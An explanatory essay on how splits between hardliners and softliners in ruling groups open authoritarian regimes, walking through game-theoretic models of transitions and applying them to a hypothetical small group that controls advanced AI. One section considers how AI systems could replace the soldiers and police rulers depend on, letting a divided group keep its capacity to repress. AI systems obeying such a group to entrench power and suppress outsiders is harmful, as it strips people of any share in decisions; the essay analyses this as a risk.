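# Splits between hardliners and softliners as a route back to political inclusion when a small group controls advanced AI

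## What the claim says and what advanced AI puts in question

In political science, a transition is the interval between one political regime and the next. Study of transitions grew rapidly in the 1980s, as elected governments replaced military ones across Latin America. The field's best-known proposition comes from O'Donnell and Schmitter (1986), who held in *Transitions from Authoritarian Rule* that there was "no transition whose beginning is not the consequence—direct or indirect—of important divisions" among the rulers themselves. They mainly meant divisions between members of the regime who want to keep power closed and members who would open it somewhat. According to Geddes (2004), in *Authoritarian Breakdown*, few generalizations about transitions were more widely accepted than this one until the early 1990s, though African and post-Soviet cases later counted against it.

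If the claim is right, people shut out of power have a chance to return when the rulers split into factions, and much then depends on whether one of those factions has a use for them.

### Where the claim came from

Guillermo O'Donnell, an Argentine political scientist, and Philippe Schmitter, then at the University of Chicago, drew the claim from a project at the Woodrow Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington. *Guillermo O'Donnell's 'Thoughtful Wishing' about Democracy and Regime Change* (Biekart, 2015) dates the groundwork to 1978, when Abraham Lowenthal, who headed the center's Latin American programme, invited O'Donnell and a few colleagues to plan a study. Three conferences followed between 1979 and 1981. Portugal and Greece had recently become democracies and Spain was becoming one, while military dictatorships still ruled Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Uruguay. The contributors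 wrote about those seven countries and a few others in southern Europe and Latin America, including Italy, Turkey, Peru and Bolivia.

In *Reflections on 'Transitology'*, Schmitter recalls that he and O'Donnell had virtually no earlier literature to draw on and relied mostly on the other participants' case studies. Some of those participants wrote their chapters before the transitions they covered had begun. The claim is a generalization from perhaps a dozen countries, several of which had not completed their transitions.

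The participants also looked at choices rather than deep causes because they wanted to know what movements could do to bring rulers down. Lowenthal called this attitude "thoughtful wishing". In *Democratization Revisited*, a talk published by the Social Science Research Council, Adam Przeworski, a political scientist who joined the project, remembers that about 40 scholars discussed the end of dictatorships without once mentioning Barrington Moore or Seymour Martin Lipset, the leading theorists of democracy at the time. Moore had traced democracy and dictatorship to the agrarian class structure of earlier centuries, and Lipset had made economic development the condition for democracy, so both theories left opponents of a dictatorship little to do but wait.

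The claim depends heavily on the words "direct or indirect". O'Donnell and Schmitter treat Brazil and Spain as the direct cases, where dominant figures high in the regime decided to liberalize while the opposition was weak and disorganized. In Portugal, middle-ranking officers opened the regime, and the popular mobilization that followed soon pushed them from liberalizing to democratizing. Greece, Peru and Argentina around 1970 fit the pattern less well. Strong civilian opposition heavily influenced the decision to open, and it took several putsches and purges before softliners controlled enough posts in the government and the armed forces to carry it out.

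A division among rulers can matter even when no faction wants a political opening. Mainwaring (1989), in *Transitions to Democracy and Democratic Consolidation*, describes rulers who quarrel over economic policy, with nationalists opposing open markets, while all of them agree that authoritarian rule should continue. The quarrel gives opponents room to mobilize, and a faction in favour of liberalizing appears only once the regime is already eroding. He interprets Argentina between 1969 and 1973 this way. If the claim includes such indirect effects, it covers nearly every case in which rulers disagreed about something serious before they gave way, which makes it hard to refute and less informative than it first sounds.

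The same chapter partly explains why splits should matter. O'Donnell and Schmitter argued that opponents alone cannot force a transition on a regime that remains cohesive and is able and willing to repress them. The likely outcomes are continued rule or armed revolutionary struggle. A split removes the regime's cohesion and often its willingness to repress. They reasoned similarly about lost wars, which had preceded many transitions. In their view, Argentina's defeat in the Falklands and the Greek fiasco in Cyprus resulted from gambles by regimes that had already reached an impasse at home. They treated separately personal dictatorships whose army is little more than the ruler's bodyguard, such as Nicaragua under Somoza. For these regimes, they saw armed insurrection as the only apparent way out.

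### Hardliners and softliners

The ruling group is the people who jointly hold decisive power in a regime, including the leader. Outsiders are everyone without a share in that group's decisions. No leader needs the backing of the whole country, or even of the whole elite. The winning coalition is the supporters the leader must keep to stay in power, and the selectorate is the pool of people the leader could draw them from. A defection occurs when, for example, a minister withdraws support from the leader or a police commander stops carrying out orders. A split is larger than a defection, because the ruling group divides into factions that pursue different goals.

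O'Donnell and Schmitter describe hardliners as people who believe that authoritarian rule can and should continue, whether openly or behind a democratic facade. Some are opportunists who care about office and spoils, and a transition that faced only them would largely be a matter of buying them off at the right moment. But the core hardliners loathe democracy as a kind of disease and believe they have a mission to root it out, and they are likely to keep plotting coups even after a democracy is in place.

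Softliners are members of a regime who come to believe that it will need some degree or form of electoral legitimation, and that it cannot wait too long before restoring certain freedoms, at least to the extent that moderate opponents at home and opinion abroad would find acceptable. In the regime's first years, they may be indistinguishable from hardliners. They can be just as willing to use repression and tolerate the security agencies' arbitrary acts, and they usually hold important posts in a regime they helped set up.

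O'Donnell and Schmitter give a historical explanation for why rulers with an army would need elections. Between the world wars, fascist and corporatist rulers could present dictatorship as a permanent form of government. Their successors after 1945 could not, so they practised repression while promising democracy later. Softliners are the people in the regime who worry about when it will have to keep that promise.

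Softliners have different motives. Some have got what they wanted from authoritarian rule and are ready to retire. Others want an opening that stops early enough to protect their posts, and others hope to win office under the new rules and will risk more for an opening. Timing is a problem for all of them. An opening is safest for the rulers when the economy is doing well and the opposition is quiet, but the softliners' colleagues then see little reason to take any risk, so the best moment tends to pass.

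O'Donnell and Schmitter were describing officers and officials who thought about elections, but the term "softliner" can be broader. For the question of re-inclusion, a softliner is any member of a ruling group who is willing to admit some outsiders or grant them rights, whatever their motive.

### Split, opening, democratization, re-inclusion

Successful transitions involve four separate events. Accounts of these transitions tend to treat the four as one because each led to the next, but in other cases each has happened without the next.

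A split may produce no opening, or none for a long time. Brazil's ruling coalition had internal tensions almost from the military takeover of 1964, but O'Donnell and Schmitter date the first relaxation of censorship to 1972.

An opening, or liberalization, is a grant of rights or political space by a regime that still holds power, such as habeas corpus, an end to press censorship, or permission to form associations. O'Donnell and Schmitter date the start of a transition from when rulers announce that they intend to extend such rights and others believe them. The rulers may intend to stop there. In the SSRC talk, Przeworski describes the offer as limited participation for some civilians in exchange for their support. If the civilians simply accept, the outcome is a broader dictatorship. Rulers can also take the grant back, as Poland's did in 1957 and 1981, although Przeworski thinks such reversals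 are rare and that dictators tend to overestimate their ability to reverse an opening.

Democratization is a change to rule by governments that win competitive elections. It may come through a pact, a negotiated agreement between elites in and out of power on the rules and limits of the new regime. Przeworski recalls that the project's participants came to regard a negotiated break as the only feasible path. Mainwaring finds few true democrats among the people who start an opening. Most wanted a regime in which they would keep power, and those who did allow for real elections thought they would win. He therefore warns against crediting democratization to the elites whose quarrel began the process. Many other people took part once those elites had signalled that change was possible.

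Re-inclusion means that outsiders regain a protected share in decisions, whether or not the result is full democracy. An election does not secure it. In Argentina, the Peronists, whose party the military had banned in 1955, returned to power in 1973, but the armed forces overthrew their government in March 1976. Mainwaring notes that O'Donnell later distinguished two transitions, the first to a democratic government and the second to a consolidated democracy. Elections can also leave many people excluded. O'Donnell and Schmitter invented the term *democradura*, or limited democracy, for regimes that democratize but restrict the freedoms of groups whom the new leaders consider dangerous or unprepared for citizenship. Protection is the hardest part of the definition to meet, because it requires that the rulers cannot cancel the outsiders' share in decisions whenever it suits them.

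### A small group in control of advanced AI

A small group of people could direct the most capable AI systems and through them hold decisive power over one or more countries. They might be the heads of a company, a president with a handful of officials, or some mixture of the two. Such a group is hypothetical, and it could well be fragile. A military junta has an officer corps and a ruling party has cadres, with ranks and procedures that settle some quarrels and supply replacements. Ten people with access to the same AI systems might have no such structure. Each would know what the others could do with that access, and any one of them might be able to lock the rest out. If a single member left, the group could lose technical knowledge that nobody else had.

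A split within the controlling group need not help anyone outside it. The quarrel could end with one faction in sole control and fewer people in charge than before, and outsiders might hear of it only afterwards. In the transitions that O'Donnell and Schmitter studied, softliners looked outward because people outside had leverage, meaning the ability to harm the other side or withhold something it needed. Some writers argue that AI systems could take over much of the work and policing that rulers have always had to get from people. If so, a faction seeking an advantage would have more reason to seize the systems than to seek public support. The 1986 argument also treats cohesion and capacity as separate conditions of a regime's safety, but with human soldiers they are hard to separate, since a divided army represses badly. With AI systems, a divided controlling group might keep its full capacity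 to repress as long as the systems obeyed someone.

For both a 1970s junta and a small group that controls advanced AI, the test is what the softliners need from outsiders and whether outsiders can still supply it. In O'Donnell and Schmitter's account, a junta's softliners want electoral legitimation, which requires voters and opposition politicians willing to compete on the terms offered. They also hope that some freedom will relieve pressure on the regime and bring them information and support that a silenced society does not provide. Once an opening is under way, they need help against the hardliners, who would have to remove them as well as repress the opposition if they staged a coup.

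On this last need, the two political scientists advised outsiders to be less cautious than was usual at the time. They argued that opponents should become more active as the danger of a coup grows, because hardliners will expect repression to be riskier when opposition is spread through many parts of society. But they warned that if the opposition threatens the army's chain of command or capitalist property rights, or if violence becomes widespread, even mild members of the regime will decide that tolerance is riskier than repression.

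Some of what softliners need can only come from abroad, which complicates the test. Spanish business had done well under Franco but still supported a transition to democracy, in part because it saw this as a requirement for joining the European Community. Spaniards outside the ruling group benefited from that requirement, though they had no power to impose it themselves.

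## Models of how a split opens a regime

A softliner who looks for support outside the ruling group takes a personal risk, because colleagues may treat this as treason. Early in the Wilson Center project, Przeworski proposed a simple model of that risk, in which an insider must decide whether to join a move toward liberalization without knowing how many others will.

### When it is safe to move

Let k be the smallest number of insiders who can defect successfully. An insider who defects with at least k − 1 others can expect a reward, while one who defects with fewer can expect punishment. An insider who stays loyal keeps the benefits of power if the defection fails but ends up on the losing side if it succeeds, so waiting is also dangerous. Collier and Norden (1992) point out in *Strategic Choice Models of Political Change in Latin America* that people who defect late may be out of favor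 with the new government.

Przeworski grouped political actors by how much they care about the odds of success. Hardliners and the most uncompromising opponents hold their positions whatever the odds. Softliners and moderate opponents base their choices on what they expect everyone else to do, so an officer whose interests have not changed may defend the regime one month and abandon it the next. Przeworski concluded that interests predict behaviour badly when expectations are changing fast.

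He also reinterpreted the usual reasons given for why regimes fall: a dying founder with no settled succession, a looming economic crisis, crowds in the streets, or foreign pressure for reform. In the model, these events act as signals. Each gives every insider grounds to think that somebody will soon make a move, which makes it less safe to be left out. A rumour of a plot can have the same effect, but private disillusion can't, because insiders don't see it in one another. Collier and Norden similarly argue that protest weakens a regime only if people read it as a sign of weakness.

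The following numbers are illustrative and describe no actual regime.

| | The move succeeds | The move fails |
|---|---|---|
| Insider joins | 6 | −10 |
| Insider stays | 0 | 4 |

If p is the chance of success, joining the move is worth 6p − 10(1 − p) and staying is worth 4(1 − p). Joining is better when 20p > 14, which means p > 0.70. An insider who would like the move to succeed but gives it a 60 percent chance will still stay.

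Outside allies can change this without changing anyone's preferences. Suppose the move needs five of ten other insiders, and each has a 0.5 chance of joining, independently of the others. (This calculation leaves out our insider's own contribution.) The chance that at least five join is about 0.62, which is too low for our insider to join. Then the softliners reach an understanding with a union federation that can stop the railways. If a rail strike contributes as much as one insider, the move needs only four of the ten. The chance that at least four join is about 0.83, which is high enough for our insider to join.

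A signal such as bad economic news can have as large an effect as the strike. If the news makes each of the ten 60 percent likely to join, the chance that at least five will is also about 0.83. In practice the two effects would reinforce each other, because the other ten are making the same calculation and also know about the railways.

Outsiders can also change the payoffs, but some generous offers make insiders less likely to move. If outsiders can shelter insiders whose move has failed, reducing the loss from 10 to 4, the required chance of success drops from 0.70 to about 0.57. If they instead promise good treatment to all members of the old regime, including those who stayed loyal to the end, and this raises the payoff from staying to 3 when the move succeeds, the required chance rises from 0.70 to about 0.82. A general amnesty may make hardliners less desperate, but it also gives the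 undecided less reason to switch sides early.

Przeworski thought the "first critical threshold" in a transition to democracy was the moment when some group in the ruling bloc sought support from forces outside it. Like O'Donnell and Schmitter, he expected no compromise from a bloc that stayed cohesive, and he observed that most dictatorships had fallen only in foreign or civil wars. When insiders seek outside support, people other than their chosen partners often mobilize too.

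By the same logic, a split does nothing for outsiders if one faction can reach k with insiders alone. That faction can stage a palace coup, so it has no reason to offer anyone else a share in decisions. Outsiders can gain only if the softliners are too weak to win by themselves and outsiders can provide the remaining support.

Collier and Norden identify some limits of this calculation. It begins only once someone has organized an alternative to the regime, because until then an isolated insider has nothing to join. Some players also count more than others, since soldiers have guns and business owners can damage the economy, so k is a weight rather than a head count. Because p is whatever the insider believes it to be, both factions have a reason to bluff. News that the odds have worsened may also scare off a movement's followers while making its leaders try harder.

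### Why rulers open a regime they mean to keep

The threshold model explains when insiders dare to act together, but not why they would begin an opening when they might lose their posts as a result. Przeworski took up this question in "Transitions to democracy", a chapter of *Democracy and the Market* (1991). He wrote that supporters of democracy have to reach it before people with weapons kill them or people who control production starve them.

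His liberalization game has two players. The liberalizers are softliners who want to relax the regime without giving up power, and civil society is made up of outsiders who could form independent organizations. The liberalizers move first and either keep the regime closed or open it a little. If they open it, outsiders either enter the regime on the terms offered, which produces a broader dictatorship, or organize on their own. If outsiders organize, the liberalizers must then choose between repression and real reform.

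To solve the game, suppose that the liberalizers value the possible outcomes as follows. The numbers are again illustrative.

| Outcome | Value to liberalizers |
|---|---|
| Broader dictatorship | 4 |
| Status quo | 3 |
| Narrower dictatorship, after successful repression | 2 |
| Transition to democracy | 1 |
| Insurrection, after failed repression | 0 |

Backward induction starts with the last decision and works back to the first. In the last decision, the liberalizers choose between reform and repression after outsiders have already organized. Reform is worth 1 to them. Repression succeeds with probability r and has an expected value of 2r, so they repress if r is above one half.

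Outsiders can foresee this. They most want a transition, would accept a broader dictatorship, and least want repression. So they organize if they expect reform, and join the regime on the liberalizers' terms if they expect a successful crackdown.

The liberalizers' first decision, whether to open the regime, depends on r. If everyone knows that r is 0.9, outsiders will enter, so the liberalizers open the regime because 4 is better than 3. If everyone knows that r is 0.2, repression is worth only 0.4 to the liberalizers. Outsiders know that the liberalizers would choose reform, so they organize. Opening would then leave the liberalizers with 1, so they keep the regime closed and get 3. When the players are well informed, the result is either a broader dictatorship or no opening, and never democracy. StudySmart's *Democratic Transitions*, a student summary of a textbook version of the game,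 gives the same result.

The liberalizers reach a transition by making two mistakes. They believe that they could still repress successfully, and that outsiders, fearing this, will accept what they are offered. They open the regime, expecting a payoff of 4. Outsiders instead organize in such numbers that the liberalizers see how badly a crackdown might go. They lower their estimate of r, the probability that repression would succeed, from 0.9 to 0.2. Repression would now probably lead to insurrection, and its expected payoff is 0.4, so they choose reform, which has a payoff of 1, even though they never wanted democracy.

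Liberalizers don't have to be certain that outsiders are weak. With these values, they will open the regime if they put the chance that outsiders are strong and would force a transition below one third. Liberalizers who secretly prefer a transition to the status quo would open the regime even if they judged the outsiders' strength correctly, but they have good reason to hide that preference from the hardliners, who could stop them at the start.

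Rulers could misjudge the opposition so badly because people living under a dictatorship have good reason to hide their real opinions in public, which is known as preference falsification (StudySmart). Hermansson (1992), in *Democratization of Eastern Europe*, adds that people differ in how many others must protest before they will join. Some will protest alone, others only if a tenth of the population does, and others only if half does. If protesting becomes slightly easier or safer, these thresholds can fall enough for each demonstration to bring out a larger one. Hermansson suggested that this was why the crowds in Leipzig and Prague in 1989 kept growing, to the surprise of the regimes and many of the marchers.

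If the two mistakes are what produce democracy, the route depends heavily on the rulers' ignorance of their opposition. A regime that could measure its opposition accurately would open only when opening posed no danger to it.

Repression sometimes works even after outsiders have organized. Przeworski's chapter lists Czechoslovakia in 1968, Brazil in 1974 and Poland in 1981 among the breakdowns that ended in reversal. Hermansson tried to explain such reversals with an even simpler game, in which the regime and the opposition each choose once between compromise and confrontation. He assumed that the regime's preferences, from best to worst, are mutual compromise, its old monopoly, open conflict and its own collapse, and that the opposition's are the regime's collapse, compromise, submission and open conflict.

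With these preferences, no pair of choices is stable. If both sides compromise, the opposition gains by pressing on. The regime then does better by cracking down, the opposition does better by submitting, and the regime is tempted to open up again. Hermansson expected the cycle to stop in practice with the regime holding a monopoly on power, and he thought this fitted the liberalizations communist rulers attempted before Gorbachev's glasnost. To explain 1989, he supposed that repression had become more damaging to the regime after the Helsinki accords and the media coverage they encouraged. If rulers come to fear open conflict more than collapse, compromise is their best choice whatever the opposition does, so the opposition presses on and pushes them out.

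Hermansson conceded that this explanation might look superficial, since it amounts to saying events changed because preferences did. He also modelled the regime as a single player, so the game contains no split. He thought a fuller model would divide the regime into hawks, doves and a middle group whose behaviour decides the outcome.

### Reformers, moderates and guarantees

Przeworski's second game divides the regime into hardliners and reformers, and its opponents into moderates and radicals. According to Wikisum's *Democracy and the market*, a set of graduate students' notes on the book, the game applies when a regime negotiates its way out of power instead of falling apart. Reformers are softliners willing to negotiate a change of regime. Moderates would accept a democracy that protects some of the old rulers' interests, while radicals want one without those protections.

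The hardliners and radicals have fixed positions, so only the reformers and moderates make choices. The reformers can stay with the hardliners or ally with the moderates, and the moderates can ally with the reformers or the radicals. The table shows how each of these two groups ranks the results, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with the reformers' number first. The rankings are illustrative, chosen to show how the problem arises.

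| | Moderates ally with radicals | Moderates ally with reformers |
|---|---|---|
| Reformers stay with hardliners | Old regime survives unchanged: 2, 1 | Old regime survives with concessions: 4, 2 |
| Reformers ally with moderates | Democracy without guarantees: 1, 4 | Democracy with guarantees: 3, 3 |

These reformers get a higher payoff by siding with the hardliners, whatever the moderates do (4 rather than 3, or 2 rather than 1). Knowing this, the moderates take the concessions. Przeworski's first version of the game, in Wikisum's account, leads to the same conclusion, that democratization would not occur with settled preferences and full knowledge.

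Suppose instead that the reformers think they could do well in elections and rank democracy with guarantees first, ahead of concessions. The reformers and moderates could now both gain from a deal, but it still fails. Once the reformers have broken with the hardliners, the moderates can get a payoff of 4 by turning to the radicals, compared with 3 for keeping their word. The reformers foresee this and stay with the hardliners. If the groups faced this choice repeatedly, the reformers could punish a betrayal the next time. Wikisum reports that Przeworski thought repetition could produce a limited democracy, but that this game is not repeated.

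Either of two changes could rescue the deal. The radicals might accept a limited democracy for the time being and pursue their aims inside it. The reformers would then have less to fear if the moderates allied with the radicals. Or the moderates might come to fear the radicals more than they fear the reformers. In the numerical example, the moderates would then rank democracy with guarantees at 4 and democracy without them at 3. They would want to keep their side of the bargain, so the reformers could safely leave the hardliners.

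In this game, outsiders' leverage depends on the radicals being strong enough that the reformers want a settlement, because an opposition with no radicals poses little threat. It also depends on the moderates being able to restrain the radicals once there is a settlement, since otherwise the moderates have little to offer the reformers.

The guarantees are undemocratic, and a typical one leaves the armed forces outside civilian control. According to Wikisum, such arrangements are unstable because a later elected government may be able to undo them, and the officers know this. The more democratic the new system, the less the promise is worth to the officers and the more reason they have to stage a coup at once. Outsiders make these promises to insiders, but re-inclusion also needs a promise from the old rulers to leave the outsiders' share alone after the crisis has passed.

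Przeworski argued that democracy cannot guarantee anyone a result, but the parties can bargain over rules that make some results more likely. His example was Sweden between 1902 and 1907. The Conservatives saw that they could not avoid some extension of the vote, so they asked for proportional representation, which they expected to stop the Liberals and Social Democrats from winning a majority. The Social Democrats preferred single-member districts won by the leading candidate but were willing to accept proportional representation. This protection is more durable than a reserved power for the army because the people it is meant to restrain also compete under it and may benefit from it later.

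O'Donnell reversed the threshold model to analyze how a new democracy can prevent a coup. As Collier and Norden describe his version, the democracy has committed defenders, committed enemies and a large neutral group. The defenders only have to keep enough of the neutrals from joining a coup, even if they never win them over. They can do this by leaving the army's internal affairs alone, or by making sure that people who take part in coups are severely punished, which in Latin America they often had not been.

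When a regime collapses without negotiating, the four-player game no longer applies, and the new rules depend on what the remaining groups know about their own strength. If one group is known to be stronger, it writes rules that favour itself. If the groups are known to be evenly matched, civil war is possible, and they may adopt democracy as a stopgap. If nobody knows who is stronger, each group has reason to protect whoever loses, so they create a system with many checks and balances. According to Wikisum, Przeworski expected this last arrangement to be the most stable. It is also the most likely to give outsiders a share of power that others cannot easily take away.

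All these games take the payoffs as given. In the SSRC talk, Przeworski said that combining the short-term choices with the long-term processes behind them is much more complicated. A dictator would rather rule by force, but over the years something changes his payoffs from force and compromise until a settlement becomes possible. The games model what happens after that change but don't explain how it comes about.

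### Other reasons to let outsiders in

In Przeworski's games, insiders admit outsiders by miscalculation or in return for protection. Economists have proposed several other motives, and their models differ widely in what outsiders must do to be admitted.

One motive for opening a regime is to defeat a rival faction. *A Theory of Minimalist Democracy* (Bidner, Francois and Trebbi, 2015) summarizes a model of this by Llavador and Oxoby (2005), set during the extension of the vote in the nineteenth century. Industrialists want policies that landlords oppose, but they cannot beat the landlords among existing voters, so they favour extending the vote to people who will side with them. For example, 40 industrialists would lose to 60 landlords, but with the votes of 50 newly enfranchised workers they would win by 90 to 60.

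This model comes closest to the split that O'Donnell and Schmitter described, because one faction turns to outsiders to beat another. The workers don't need to threaten anybody, but their interests must overlap with the industrialists', the industrialists must have enough influence over the rules to change them, and the landlords must be willing to accept the result of a vote. The workers' leverage is their votes, which the industrialists need and which the workers get only through the reform. This also limits who gets in, because a faction recruiting allies has no reason to admit people who would vote for the other side.

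Lizzeri and Persico (2004) propose a motive for extending the vote that much of an elite could share. As Bidner and colleagues describe the argument, whichever group within a small elite is temporarily decisive channels money to itself, even though public goods would serve the elite as a whole better. Extending the vote changes what politicians compete over.

An elite can gain on average by extending the vote to outsiders. Suppose a government has 100 to spend and an electorate of ten, all from the elite. A politician can offer six of them about 17 each, or can spend the money on a public good worth 12 to each person. The six prefer the transfers, so the politician who offers them wins. The ten then receive an average of only 10 each. Now add ten outsiders to the electorate. A majority takes eleven votes, and transfers would give those eleven about 9 each, so the public good wins. The original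 ten now get 12 each instead of an average of 10, and the newcomers also get 12 each.

In this model too, outsiders don't need to be able to threaten the elite, but their votes must count and there must be enough of them to make buying a majority expensive. The model also suggests that an insider who could rely on always being among the favoured six would lose from the reform, and so would have good reason to become a hardliner. Lizzeri and Persico applied the argument to nineteenth-century Britain, where they held that a wider franchise led to more spending on public goods.

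Averting a revolution is a much more demanding motive, because it requires outsiders who could start one. Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) stress that political institutions determine who will hold power in future as well as who benefits today. This explains why an elite under threat might give up power instead of handing out money. Protesters know that they will eventually go home, and that the elite will then have a strong incentive to stop paying.

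Suppose outsiders can threaten a revolt in only one year in ten. A promise of 10 a year is then worth about 1 a year to them on average, because the elite will honour it only in the years when they can threaten a revolt. If a revolution would bring them a net 3 a year, they will reject the promise. They might accept the vote if it brought them 5 a year, since it gives them power in the other nine years too. These numbers are also illustrative.

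Acemoglu and Robinson's mechanism can operate even when the elite is completely united, so it is a rival to the claim that transitions begin with splits. Outsiders who can mount a credible revolt may not need a softliner. The economist Albert Hirschman had earlier described reformers who used the fear of revolution to persuade conservatives to give way. As Collier and Norden note, he also warned that revolutionaries may redouble their efforts when they see that reform is about to remove their grievance.

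A concession may also reveal that the rulers are weak. *Emergence and Persistence of Extreme Political Systems* (Buchheim and Ulbricht 2014) models this with insiders who know how vulnerable the regime is and outsiders who do not. The chance that a revolt succeeds is θ × h(s), where θ is the regime's vulnerability and h(s) rises with the number of people who join, s. Insiders can reduce s by enfranchising some of the potential rebels, but outsiders may infer from the offer that θ is high. So insiders sometimes take a tough stance when a moderate reform might have kept the peace, and some of those confrontations end in revolt.

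In Buchheim and Ulbricht's model, reforms, when they occur, admit a majority of the population, while successful revolts bring a minority to power because only those who took part form the new regime. If this is right, outsiders as a whole do better when insiders admit them than when some of them take power by revolt. But Buchheim and Ulbricht assume that all insiders have the same preferences. They also assume that nobody who gains political power through reform can lose it again, so the model does not explain how to secure this protection, which re-inclusion requires.

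Bidner and colleagues assume that citizens cannot threaten the rulers at all. Their model has a leader and an insider, a rival member of the elite. The leader can share some benefits of office, such as money and jobs, but not others, such as status. Each period, the leader offers the insider a share, and the insider decides whether to attempt a coup. The loser of a coup dies. If there is no coup, they hold an election, and the leader decides whether to respect the result.

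A simplified version with illustrative numbers shows why elections might help. Suppose holding office is worth 10 and a coup succeeds 40 percent of the time, so attempting one is worth 4 to the insider. A leader who can give away 8 of the 10 can easily buy the insider off, but one who can give away only 2 cannot. Adding a 30 percent chance of winning the office in an election, worth 3, raises the insider's total from keeping the peace to 5, which is more than the coup is worth.

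A leader who loses an election steps down only because the insider threatens a coup, which would be dangerous for the insider too. A leader who refused to go could propose that both sides forget the matter and return to the old arrangement. If they had been sharing power by tossing a coin, the insider would be tempted to agree, because the coin's odds would be the same as before. In an election, the leader's odds get worse after ignoring a defeat, because voters suspect that such a leader is one of the rare rulers who will never leave and who may be dangerous to ordinary people. The two sides can't return to the old arrangement on its old terms, so the insider has reason to carry out the threat.

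In this model, citizens can get the vote without having any leverage, and voting gives them almost no influence over policy. They can withhold support from a leader who cheats, which helps members of the elite trust one another. The model does require leverage within the elite, because someone other than the leader must be able to attempt a coup with a reasonable chance of success. The benefits of office must also be hard to share. If they are easy to share, as oil revenue is, the leader can buy off rivals without holding meaningful elections.

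Bidner and colleagues criticize models in which mass protest enforces election results. They ask why citizens who are strong enough to make a defeated leader leave so often fail to obtain civil liberties and better government. They acknowledge that the Arab Spring of 2011 is an obvious case of pressure from below, but in data on 122 democratizations between 1960 and 2010, they find that unrest was only marginally higher beforehand. Competitive elections appeared abruptly at democratization, while the study's measure of ordinary people's influence on politics initially rose only about two fifths as much and took some 15 years to catch up.

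This timing is more consistent with a bargain among elites than with elites giving in to the public, although it does not establish why any particular elite acted. Elections can also fall far short of re-inclusion. When countries with competitive elections but little popular influence changed regime type, they were about twice as likely to stop being democracies of any kind as to become full democracies.

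## Models of when a divided ruling group holds together or purges the losers

Rulers who fall out with one another can settle the quarrel and stay in office together, or the stronger faction can remove the weaker one, so a split doesn't have to lead either side to seek allies outside the ruling group. Geddes (1999), in *What Do We Know About Democratization After Twenty Years?*, argued that the result depends on what insiders would lose by giving up office, which differs greatly between military officers, party officials and a dictator's personal followers.

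She classified dictatorships by who controls access to power. In a military regime, a group of officers chooses the ruler and has some influence on policy. In a single-party regime, the party controls political careers and has some power over its leader. In a personalist regime, one person decides who gets office and its rewards, even if he is a military officer or has founded a party.

### Officers, party factions and cliques

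According to the research Geddes reviewed, most professional officers value the survival and effectiveness of the armed forces above everything else, and the worst outcome for an army is for one part of it to fight another. Some officers want to govern and some would rather stay in the barracks, but nearly all want the army to act together. In her example, most prefer the barracks and a minority prefers to govern.

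| | Minority chooses to govern | Minority chooses the barracks |
|---|---|---|
| Majority chooses to govern | 4, 5 | 0, −10 |
| Majority chooses the barracks | 3, −20 | 5, 4 |

Each faction does best by doing whatever the other does. The minority slightly prefers governing to being in the barracks (payoffs of 5 and 4), but its members may face demotion, prison or death if the army divides.

The same reasoning applies when officers already hold power and are considering giving it up. Let q be the minority's estimate of the chance that the majority will go back to the barracks. Staying in office is worth 5(1 − q) − 20q to the minority, and leaving is worth −10(1 − q) + 4q, so leaving is better once q passes about 0.38. Even officers who enjoy governing will give it up if they see a fair chance that their colleagues will too. The threshold depends on Geddes's numbers, but *Authoritarian Breakdown*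 replaces them with simple rankings and still finds an incentive to move together.

In a game like this, anyone who makes a convincing first move can bring the rest along. In 1981, a small group of Spanish officers seized the parliament in Madrid and expected the king and the rest of the army to go along. Geddes thinks most officers would have done so if King Juan Carlos had not started telephoning senior commanders to say he would resist. Some officers sided with him out of loyalty, and others because they learned from his calls which way their colleagues would go.

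Softliners and hardliners can both use this advantage. A military president who announces a return to the barracks can usually get the army to follow him, but most officers may also go along if hardliners oust a moderate president. Coups are fairly common under military rule, and they usually replace the leader without ending the regime.

Military regimes are fragile because all but the most senior officers can usually resume their careers with their status intact after giving up power, and nervous new governments often raise their pay and budgets. So a split in an army can return power to civilians even if neither faction needs civilian allies. It may also produce a more reliable handover than a forced concession. Geddes found that military governments rarely break the agreements they make on leaving power, because they negotiate them when most officers want to leave.

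Party officials have simpler preferences. They want to hold office. The next table lists the payoff to a rival faction first, then the payoff to the leader's faction.

| | Leader's faction in office | Leader's faction out of office |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals in office | 8, 10 | 5, 1 |
| Rivals out of office | 3, 9 | 0, 0 |

In the top-right cell, the party has lost power and the rivals keep some seats in opposition. With the payoffs Geddes assigned, each faction does better in office whatever the other does. This makes the situation more stable than the stag hunt to which she compared it, in which the hunters must surround the animal together and anyone who wanders off spoils the hunt for all. In a stag hunt, a hunter who expects the others to wander off should leave too.

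The leader's faction gets 9 if it excludes the rivals and 10 if it includes them, so ruling parties tend to co-opt their critics. On these numbers, exclusion would also change what the rivals want, by giving them a reason to hope the regime ends. They get 3 if they are out of office while the party rules, but 5 if the party falls and they sit in the new legislature.

Members of a personal ruler's clique face harsher choices. Geddes's *Authoritarian Breakdown* models these choices as a sequence of moves because the ruler moves first. The ruler's faction either shares the spoils or keeps them for itself. The rival faction then either supports the ruler or plots against him, and a plot succeeds with probability p, which is usually low.

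Suppose, for illustration, that a successful plot is worth 10 to the ruler's rivals and a failed one −10. If the chance of success is 0.3, plotting is worth −4, and the rivals stay loyal even if the ruler gives them nothing. If the ruler falls ill and the chance rises to 0.6, plotting is worth 2, and he has to give them more than 2 to keep them loyal. Here the ruler's faction gains by excluding people, since fewer followers then share the proceeds of office. Those it pushes out may face poverty, exile, prison or assassination. Those who remain have good reason to keep the regime in power, because they can expect little from any successor.

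A serious quarrel should therefore be most dangerous to a military regime, because it threatens the unity that officers value most, and they can restore that unity by leaving office without losing much. Party officials would give up much more by leaving, and clique members might lose everything. Geddes's data on 163 regimes broadly fit this ordering. She thought this ordering explained why the claim that transitions begin with splits fits Latin American juntas better than Africa or Eastern Europe.

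An economic crisis tends to divide rulers of every kind into hardliners and moderates. In a military regime, the division itself persuades many officers that they should give up power. Ruling parties often respond to the crisis by granting modest political rights, which sometimes distracts people from their economic grievances. In a personalist regime, the hardliners shut the moderates out of the shrinking spoils, and some of the moderates then join the opposition. Outsiders therefore gain these allies only after they have lost the posts that would have made them most useful.

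The clique's weak exit options also make its concessions less reliable. Foreign donors pressed Mobutu of Zaire and Eyadéma of Togo into accepting multiparty elections, but both then manipulated the electoral rules and intimidated their opponents.

### Allies who cannot see the leader's power grow

A regime can change from one of these types to another, and the people who set it up often try to prevent that. Before the Argentine coup of 1976, factions in the armed forces spent months negotiating rules for sharing power. In Chile, officers chose Augusto Pinochet to lead a junta that was meant to be collegial, partly because they thought he was a wooden professional who respected rules, but he concentrated power in his own hands. Geddes observes that bargains made before a coup are often unenforceable.

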